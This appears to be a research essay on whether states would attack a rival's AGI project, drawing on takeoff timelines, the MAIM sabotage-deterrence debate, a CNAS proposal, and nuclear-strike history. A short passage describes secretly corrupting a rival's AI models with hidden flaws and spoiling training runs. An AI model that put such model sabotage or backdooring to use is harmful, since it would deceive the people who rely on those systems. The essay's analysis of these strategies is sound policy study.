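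Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes much further. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, and says that companies, defence contractors and officials all profit from exaggerating it. His forecast now looks rash, although he defines AGI very strictly, as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. His warning about exaggeration doesn't depend on the forecast. He worries that governments will expect too much of AI and stumble into long wars that it can't win for them. The attacker would then be overestimating its own AI rather than fearing a rival's AGI.

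Belief in AGI's power is still not enough to make leaders attack. Mueller notes that leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. He sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think AI has made the world much more dangerous.

### What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

President Trump clearly thinks AI matters. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying "we're leading China by a lot" and reports that he said the United States would keep its lead. In the same remarks, he compared the fear that AI could kill everyone to several things he regards as hoaxes, including global warming.

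These are the views of someone who thinks he is winning an important economic and technological contest. A leader who feels far ahead has little reason to attack a rival's AI programme. Kreps points out that the 2025 plan also endorsed open models, which anyone can download. A government that thought the next model might be a decisive weapon would be unlikely to encourage companies to give models away. The greater danger is that Chinese leaders could interpret a promise to stay ahead as a plan for permanent dominance.

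In January 2026 Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the Industrial Revolution and the early internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). Both changed the balance of power over decades, and neither gave one country a sudden and permanent victory. If Xi takes the comparison seriously, he has reason to build factories and train engineers, but little reason to bomb another country.

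China's current five-year plan may mention AGI, but the translation is uncertain. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, and encourages people to explore ways of developing the technology. But in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader points out that Chinese plans have used the same phrase since 2017, and that "general-purpose AI" may be a better translation. If so, an American official could read the plan as a bid for AGI when its drafters meant something much more ordinary.

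Specialists also disagree about Beijing's intentions. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project for the Communist Party. The two views are compatible if China is working hard on AGI without expecting it to be decisive. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

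The two governments' actions after Brockman's announcement are more informative than most of these statements. Neither government behaved as though the other was about to gain irresistible power. Three weeks after the announcement, Xi went to Washington for a three-day summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports a plan for further talks.

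The summit also made the terminology more confusing. Trump had begun to call all AI "super intelligence", and the White House said that he and Xi had agreed to use the term. If officials use it even for chatbots, an intelligence agency will need a different term to warn them about actual superintelligence.

Public statements are limited evidence, because a government planning an attack would have good reason to sound relaxed. Leaders can also express a dramatic belief without acting on it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, yet Negele and colleagues found European governments poorly prepared for AGI. And beliefs can change quickly after a shock, such as a cyberattack that no human team could have carried out.

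### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", a long period in which everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody can tell how close a rival is. In her view, wars and crises come mainly from states misreading each other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and intentions and had repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are for a serious mistake.

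She therefore prefers fast progress that others can see. Governments and companies would keep their designs secret but publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they used. Energy use and hardware inspections could help confirm what they reported. Once AGI existed, states could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rivals' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

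Brundage warns that racing makes everyone careless, which is an argument against going faster. Kreps accepts that openness would be hard to arrange. A state that revealed its progress while its rival hid could put itself at a disadvantage, and China might decide that secrecy served it better. A faster race would make secrecy more tempting. She also accepts that AI systems can make errors that compound if decision-makers trust them too much. She proposes that armed forces test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

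Her argument also assumes that the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives. If AGI has no clear threshold, the uncertainty may continue, because governments would then wonder who was close to superintelligence. In her historical example, the superpowers did learn more about each other after 1962, but they also built missile submarines and hardened silos that made a disarming strike much less attractive. Better information would have reassured them much less if it had shown that one side could destroy the other's weapons.

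Kreps's case for speed also depends on how far away AGI is. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In other chapters of the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe suggest the early to mid-2030s, Mueller doesn't expect it before the 2030s, and Brundage predicts something like it by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closest, the murky period will be short, and racing to shorten it would gain little. Kreps's case for openness is much stronger, and governments could be open without racing.

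### Days, months or years

Researchers use the word "takeoff" for the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. To stop a takeoff by force, a rival would have to notice it, decide to attack and carry out the attack before the takeoff ended.

Past crises give some idea of how long states take to recognise a threat and act on it. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after a spy plane photographed Soviet missiles there, and his experts knew what the photographs showed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition took more than five months to assemble its forces and start bombing. Missiles or cyberattacks against targets a military had already mapped could begin within days. Recognising AGI would probably take longer than any other step in the response.

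| Length of takeoff | Would rivals notice? | Could they decide and attack? | Could they do something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Probably only afterwards | Only by attacking beforehand, on suspicion | Very little |
| Months | Probably, with good intelligence | Yes, in a hurry | Perhaps steal the AI or make a rough deal |
| Years | Almost certainly | Yes, with time to plan | Catch up, negotiate, protect their nuclear forces |

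A takeoff lasting days would leave no time for a war to stop it. Even the owner's government might not find out until the takeoff was over. War could start only before the takeoff, if other states suspected it was coming, or afterwards, if the owner tried to use its new power and others resisted.

A takeoff lasting months would be the most dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs three months to be convinced, one to decide and one to prepare. A four-month takeoff would be over before the rival could attack, while an eight-month one would leave it three months in which to do so. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be especially likely if it were evident that the other side's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Eight months would also leave very little time to negotiate. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took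 about a year to negotiate, even though those two governments had decades of practice.

If takeoff took years, rivals would have plenty of time to attack but also more reasons to wait. No single new model would seem worth a war, and rivals would have another chance each year to copy or steal the leader's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because businesses have to change how they work before they benefit. Narayanan adds in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can spread. A government could also spend those years preparing for war, but both sides would have far more opportunities to avoid it.

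Governments won't know in advance how fast an AI takeoff will be. A government that expects one to take days has to act on early, ambiguous signs, such as a company's announcement that the AGI era has begun. Treating every such announcement as an emergency may lead it to start a war over a false one, but if it gets used to ignoring them, it may also ignore one that is true.

A software takeoff might last a few weeks, but armed forces would still need years to build new weapons and learn to use them. A rival that missed the takeoff could therefore still notice the military build-up, but by then it would be deciding whether to attack a country that already had superintelligence to help defend it.

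## Could an attack stop a rival's AGI, and at what cost?

The argument's fourth premise is that a government that recognises a rival's AGI project in time can stop it by force, with consequences it can bear. AGI projects have many weak points, so an attacker could almost certainly do some damage. It is much less clear that the damage would last, or that an attack large enough to cause lasting damage could stay short of war.

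### What an attacker could aim at

Data centres are the obvious targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to be put underground easily. But there are many of these buildings, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on them in 2026 alone.

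Delaney counts attacks on American AI as effective if they delay it by at least six months. To estimate how much computing power an attacker would have to destroy to do that, suppose a country doubles its computing power every year and can keep doing so after an attack. Losing half of it would then set the country back one year, and losing three-quarters would set it back two. On this simple picture, a six-month delay would require destroying about 29% of the country's computing power (1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29).

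Destroying only the data centre where a company was training its best model would probably achieve much less. Most AI chips run models for customers, and a government that cared enough could move the training to those chips within weeks. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to hit many sites across the country, which would look like the start of a war.

Chip factories are harder to replace. The most advanced ones take years to build, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on their chips. The Hoover Institution (2026) counts both among the scarce inputs to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. But chips already in use would keep running, so cutting off new ones would do little to stop a project close to success. Many of the best factories are in Taiwan, and damaging them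 would hurt companies worldwide, probably including the attacker's own.

Electricity is another weak point, because power lines and substations are hard to guard. Repairs can take hours or many months. But the same lines may supply homes and hospitals, and a government might treat a long blackout as an attack on its population.

An AI model is much easier to replace than the building it runs in, because it is a set of files that a company with a spare copy can restore quickly. An attacker might do better to corrupt the model secretly. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. Even a false claim might make American generals afraid to rely on the models.

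The researchers are scarce, too. The Hoover Institution says the elite engineers and data scientists number only in the hundreds. Murdering them would slow a project for a while and would probably enrage the public. It would also cause less delay as AI took over more of the research, which is when rivals would fear the project most.

Cyberattacks can reach several of these targets without killing anyone, but they rarely do lasting damage. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026). AI agents could supply some of that expertise. But the country most tempted to attack would often have the weaker AI, and its rival could use better AI to find and fix security holes before the attacker could use them.

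### Sabotage as a deterrent

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea of deterrence by sabotage, relies on this vulnerability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. They expect a threatened state to have a range of responses, from mild to severe:

1. Spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
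2. Sabotage it covertly, for instance by spoiling a training run.
3. Attack its data centres or their power supply openly with cyber weapons.
4. Bomb the data centres.

Delaney adds even more extreme steps, including nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across much of the country and could set AI development back by years. He thinks a few explosions would be enough and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile. This might be the most reliable way to stop American AI, but a president would almost certainly treat it as the start of a nuclear war.

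The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side knows that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never finds out who attacked it. A government that expects to lose its project just before it succeeds has less reason to start, and more reason to accept inspections and a slower pace.

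They don't expect this to last for ever. They hope MAIM would hold off a dash for superintelligence for some years, until states could check on each other more reliably. In the meantime, they want governments to discuss which developments would provoke sabotage, make clear how their responses would escalate, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. Delaney adds that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres well away from cities and military bases, so that attacks on them kill fewer people.

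When nuclear deterrence works, nobody fires a missile, but MAIM could involve regular sabotage even when it was working. Somebody could mistake each warning attack for the beginning of a larger conflict.

### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AGI project, since it would lose the project whether it gave up or was sabotaged. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, likewise doubts that sabotage would do enough harm to deter a determined state.

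Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and the project would cost 10. Trying to build it would be worthwhile unless sabotage had more than a 90% chance of success. If a successful attack also did other damage worth 50, that threshold would fall to 60%. But the more damage an attack did, the more likely the victim would be to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could threaten to sabotage only the riskiest way of building superintelligence, "intelligence recursion", which is their term for AI research that runs without human involvement. A state would then still have a slower route that nobody would sabotage. If that route were worth 40 in the example above, the state would prefer it if sabotage of the faster route were more likely than not to succeed.

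This is a good reply if the slower route is available. But a state that suspected its rival of racing ahead in secret would value that route much less. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on defences, which would slow it down. They also argue that fortifying a project despite requests for openness would confirm the state's belligerent intentions. That is less convincing, because a frightened state with no plan to dominate anyone would also want to protect its data centres.

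Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. A state could add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth attacking. Delaney and the proposal's defenders reply that ambiguous threats can deter. For example, nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it faced no risk.

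NATO can see a jet, whereas fully automated research might show no outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter this kind of research, but they say that most of the leading companies are planning for it. They also concede that "AGI" would be a vacuous threshold.

Poor visibility makes this problem worse. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit, and that a sudden leap could surprise them. Abecassis thinks the dangerous phase might last only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put it at months to years. They add that inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

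Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose security strong enough to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services, because spies who can see a project are less likely to imagine the worst. Weaker security would also let those spies steal the models, which might reduce the need for an attack. But few governments would deliberately leave their most valuable technology open to theft.

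Peter Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis question whether governments would understand the danger early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. This is plausible, so states may have the means of sabotage long before any leader believes in superintelligence. Bombing a rival's civilian data centres, by contrast, is far outside the present rules of international conduct.

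### Who would back down?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that faulty intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja instead see a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They say that the race to superintelligence creates the risk of escalation, and that MAIM is an attempt to manage that risk.

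Retaliation would be no less likely even if they are right about the source of the danger. If China disabled an American project in what it considered self-defence, the United States would still have to decide how to respond to an attack on its territory, and it could just as easily call its response self-defence.

Delaney estimates the odds of each step in such a confrontation, with China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If the attack succeeded, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that sabotage would force the United States to slow down.

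The same numbers imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down. War would not necessarily follow, because the attacks might be purely digital and the United States might continue its work in better-protected data centres. But war seems most likely in these cases, which are two-thirds as probable as those in which the threat works. These estimates rest on one researcher's judgement, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

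He thinks the United States would back down mainly because American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A president could also avoid seeming to give in by blaming a slowdown on worries about AI safety. China would have to slow down as well, since Americans would be unlikely to accept sabotage by a country that was still racing to build AGI. But a president might regard any concession as weakness, or think China was bluffing because it has issued so many "final warnings" before.

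### What Jacob Stokes asked Washington to prepare

In late August 2026, Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS. A proposal in it drew brief international news coverage of these questions in September. Collins (2026) reported on the proposal in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and Wilkins (2026) mocked it in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* as a plan to "simply bomb" the competition.

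Stokes makes nine recommendations, and none is to carry out a bombing. He wants the United States to hold an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. His other recommendations include tracking how close AI systems are to important thresholds and setting up diplomatic channels about AI with allies and China.

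He does want the government to study bombing, though. American agencies would assess diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China had AGI. They would work out which facilities they would need to hit, with what weapons, and how likely a strike would be to cause a general war. At an event after publication, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start deciding what intelligence would justify such measures.

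Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous of these options and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Wilkins quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers theft legally and morally defensible because of China's alleged theft of American technology, but warns that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets.

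The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was therefore more accurate than Collins's headline, which presented a proposal to study an attack as a call to carry one out. Armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, so Stokes's recommendations are weak evidence that the United States would attack. But they do show that some American analysts now consider the possibility worth planning for, even though the United States is ahead.

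People in China could easily see the proposal as a threat. Guancha's *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres") described it as justifying attacks on civilian infrastructure with a technology that does not yet exist, and as a push towards "hot war". If Chinese officials respond by making similar plans, each country will have another reason to think the other is preparing to attack.

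### Protect, threaten and reassure

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives three ways a country can try to prevent an attack on its AI. The country can protect its AI so that an attack would achieve little, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals that they have less to fear.

Protection, threats and reassurance each have a drawback. Protection takes years, and a rival that sees it coming may decide to attack before it is finished. Threats work best against large attacks that the victim can trace. The United States could plausibly threaten to bomb a country that bombed its data centres, but a threat to go to war over a sabotaged training run would be hard to believe. Reassurance costs little money but is difficult to combine with the other two, because a promise not to dominate anyone sounds less sincere from a country that is fortifying its data centres and threatening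 its rivals.

Mazarr recommends a similar mixture of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy puts more weight on resilience. The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the developments that made the Cold War rivalry more stable.

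They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new weapons a rival's AI might produce. The first measure would make an attack on American AI less useful. The second would also give the United States less reason to attack a rival, because it could live more safely with the rival's AGI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

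This conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain easy to sabotage. The safer approach depends largely on how much power AGI would bring. If rivals could adapt to AGI, a well-protected industry would be reassuring, because attacking it would gain them little. Protecting a project would frighten rivals more if superintelligence could bring lasting dominance, because they would know they might soon be unable to stop it.

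The same measure can therefore prevent an attack or provoke one. A government could reduce the danger by protecting what helps it survive an attack, such as power grids and military communications, before the projects that rivals fear most. But the same companies and data centres often support both.

### Data centres have already come under attack

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks did not start a new conflict.

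Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres show that a government might treat commercial data centres as military targets, and that a company's nationality can endanger its buildings in other countries. They are much weaker evidence about a fight over AGI, because Amazon rents computing power to ordinary businesses and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI. An attack on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would also carry a much greater risk, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons and the countries hosting Amazon's data centres do not.

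### When the target has nuclear weapons

The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Destroying data centres would not affect the victim's ability to use those weapons, so an attacker would have to hope that the victim chose not to.

The victim might not realise that the attack was limited. China's main intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders who saw one coming would have little reason to assume it was a conventional weapon aimed at a data centre. AI is also becoming part of both countries' economies and armed forces, and Delaney warns that an attack on it might therefore seem more hostile than the attacker intended. If AI helped to run China's air defences, Chinese leaders might think an American strike on their data centres was meant to clear the way for bombers.

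An attacker that succeeded once would also have to attack again. If the first attack delayed a project by a year, the victim could rebuild with better protection and a much stronger wish for revenge, and the attacker would face the same choice again. If, for example, each attack had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the total risk after five attacks would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

Nuclear-armed states can fight without using their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025 and stopped after four days. But neither was trying to destroy something that the other believed would decide its future. If the United States thought its AI lead was vital, it might be much less willing to stop fighting after losing that lead.

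A leader would also have to weigh the chance that a strike would cause a nuclear war. Suppose a president thinks a rival's project has a 50% chance of ending the country's independence, and that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this. The strike would reduce the danger by 25 percentage points. It would make sense only if its chance of causing a nuclear war were below 25%, assuming nuclear war would be as bad as losing independence, or below 2.5% if nuclear war would be ten times as bad.

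Nobody can measure the risk of nuclear war precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%. In the example, the decision to attack depends on that difference. A president who wanted to attack could probably find advisers who believed the lower number.

A strike would become more tempting if sabotage, theft and negotiation had all failed. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. Russia also has a nuclear arsenal large enough to make retaliating against it very dangerous.

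A leader might also accept a higher risk if they feared that the rival's AI would kill everyone, or that losing the race would mean losing power at home.

If the two countries were at war over Taiwan, they would already be running a serious risk of nuclear war, and a strike on data centres might add relatively little to it. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would then seem less outlandish.

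## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

The history of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent, because no government has ever had to decide whether to bomb a rival's AGI project. Since 1945, several governments have watched an enemy get close to the bomb and had to choose whether to attack, bargain or accept it. They have discussed attacking much more often than they have attacked. Some of the attacks ended within minutes, and others led to wars.

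### The United States and the Soviet bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that some American officers wanted to attack first. In 1947 a board evaluating atomic tests recommended that the United States be ready to strike a potential enemy before that enemy could do the country significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, agreed that President Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

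Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile also points to the American ideal of never striking first, and to the unsettled question of whether hostile Soviet speeches would justify an attack or the Soviet Union would first have to explode a bomb. When General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the air force removed him from his post.

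The military case was weak too, because the United States had no quick way to win even with a monopoly on atomic weapons. An official study in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. American planners also thought the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe.

The Soviet side is closer to the argument about AGI. Stalin's main rival, the United States, already had a weapon that had destroyed two cities, and he could not be sure that it wouldn't use the weapon against the Soviet Union. Instead of attacking, he ordered a crash programme, used spies inside the American project and had his own bomb within four years.

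Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's present lead in AI to the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb. He suggests that China may be thinking of "getting its retaliation in first", most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and the island's chip industry. China might not need to invade, since it could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. That is a plausible route to a crisis, but his analogy gives at least as much reason to expect China to do what the Soviet Union did, which was to steal the technology and catch up.

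### China's programme, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy worried a great deal about China building a nuclear bomb. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the options presented to him included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. The debate continued under President Johnson. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. The article adds that American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but it wasn't interested.

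American experts disagreed about how dangerous a nuclear China would be. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) collects their forecasts. RAND analysts expected China to remain "cautious and rational", but one Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it. In April 1964 a State Department official concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". The official added that a strike might miss important facilities and that China would go on building the bomb afterwards. China tested its first nuclear device that October.

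The test showed that a strike could easily have failed. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, because they had found a reactor that could make it. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts knew about but thought had not been running long enough to make the material. If the United States had bombed only the reactor, China could still have tested its bomb on time.

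Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme. By then China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport, and border talks followed. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union seriously meant to attack or wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

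Other governments have come close to attacking a rival's nuclear plants. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved plans to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant, but India abandoned the raid at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks the raid might well have led to war. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex, and its defence secretary, William Perry, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". A deal ended the crisis, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

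The United States sometimes got its way without force. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea not to buy a French reprocessing plant and pressed Taiwan to close a reactor, as RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) notes. The pressure worked because both depended on American protection, and the United States has no comparable leverage over China.

### Strikes that stayed limited

Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria, and neither attack started a war. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help.

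Both targets were unusually easy. Each country depended on one main facility and neither was close to having a bomb, so Israel could cause a long delay with a single raid. Iraq and Syria also had reasons not to retaliate. Iraq was already fighting Iran, which had slightly damaged Osirak in 1980. Syria wanted to hide what it had been building, and bulldozed the ruins. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid on Syria at the time, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond.

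In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian nuclear reactor. Bush thought the air force could do it easily, but he refused because he believed an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback".

The Osirak raid may also have been less successful than it looked. *Revisiting Osirak* draws on Iraqi sources to argue that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but within a decade the country was close to being able to build a bomb. Supporters of the raid can reply that Iraq would have got there sooner with a working reactor. Either way, the raid gained Israel some time but gave Saddam Hussein a stronger motive to develop nuclear weapons.

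### The wars with Iraq and Iran

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq, saying that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and the invaders found no stockpiles. The war fits Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war under uncertainty, since the attackers feared a programme they could not rule out. But they also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and it's hard to know whether they would have invaded over weapons alone.

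Iran had a nuclear programme but had not built a bomb when Israel attacked in June 2025. On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. The war ended in a ceasefire after 12 days of fighting. Early intelligence suggested that the attacks had delayed the programme by several months or, at best, a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). Iran then stopped inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visiting the bombed sites, so outsiders knew less about its programme than before.

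On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* explains that their aims this time included regime change as well as destroying the nuclear programme. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil exports. A ceasefire took effect in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum ending the war. The draft terms required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

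The uranium is apparently still there. In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where it believes Iran is storing the material, and raised concerns about another enrichment site nearby that it has never inspected. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) also reports that negotiations have stalled. Vice President Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in that month's elections, but President Trump said he would "do it again".

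Iran is the clearest example of a country that suffered large attacks because its enemies feared what it might soon be able to build. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran became less secure as it got closer to a bomb between 2023 and 2025. Iran's leaders had hoped that being close would deter attacks, but it did not. If the same were true of AI, a country with a nearly finished project might be in more danger than one that was far behind or had already succeeded.

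Unlike Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, Iran had spread its programme over many sites, buried some of them and learned enough to rebuild. To delay the programme for long, an attacker had to hit many targets, return later or try to replace the government, which helped turn strikes into wars. The American and Chinese AI industries resemble Iran's programme more than Syria's single reactor because they have many data centres.

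### When do states attack?

The best-known statistical study of such attacks is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010). (This is the same Sarah Kreps who prefers a faster and more open race to AGI.) Fuhrmann and Kreps gathered all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted a state as seriously considering an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one, asked another country to help with one or argued for one in private.

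States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if:

- they had already fought the country concerned;
- that country was highly autocratic;
- the two countries had very different foreign policy interests.

Fear of retaliation and concern about international condemnation made no clear difference to whether states attacked. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that a state will accept serious consequences if it feels threatened enough. In 2020 Fox and colleagues used Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result for past conflict. This confirms the calculation, but it can't show whether past wars cause attacks or whether both result from hostility between the two countries.

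Actual attacks were rare. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons were targeted, most of them during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), a summary of their research, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007.

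In that summary, the two researchers also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They doubted that bombing would work, since Iran's sites were scattered and perhaps hidden, and its engineers could rebuild them. They were largely right about the results. The attack did come, but only after Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024, which fits fairly well with their theory that past fighting makes such attacks more likely.

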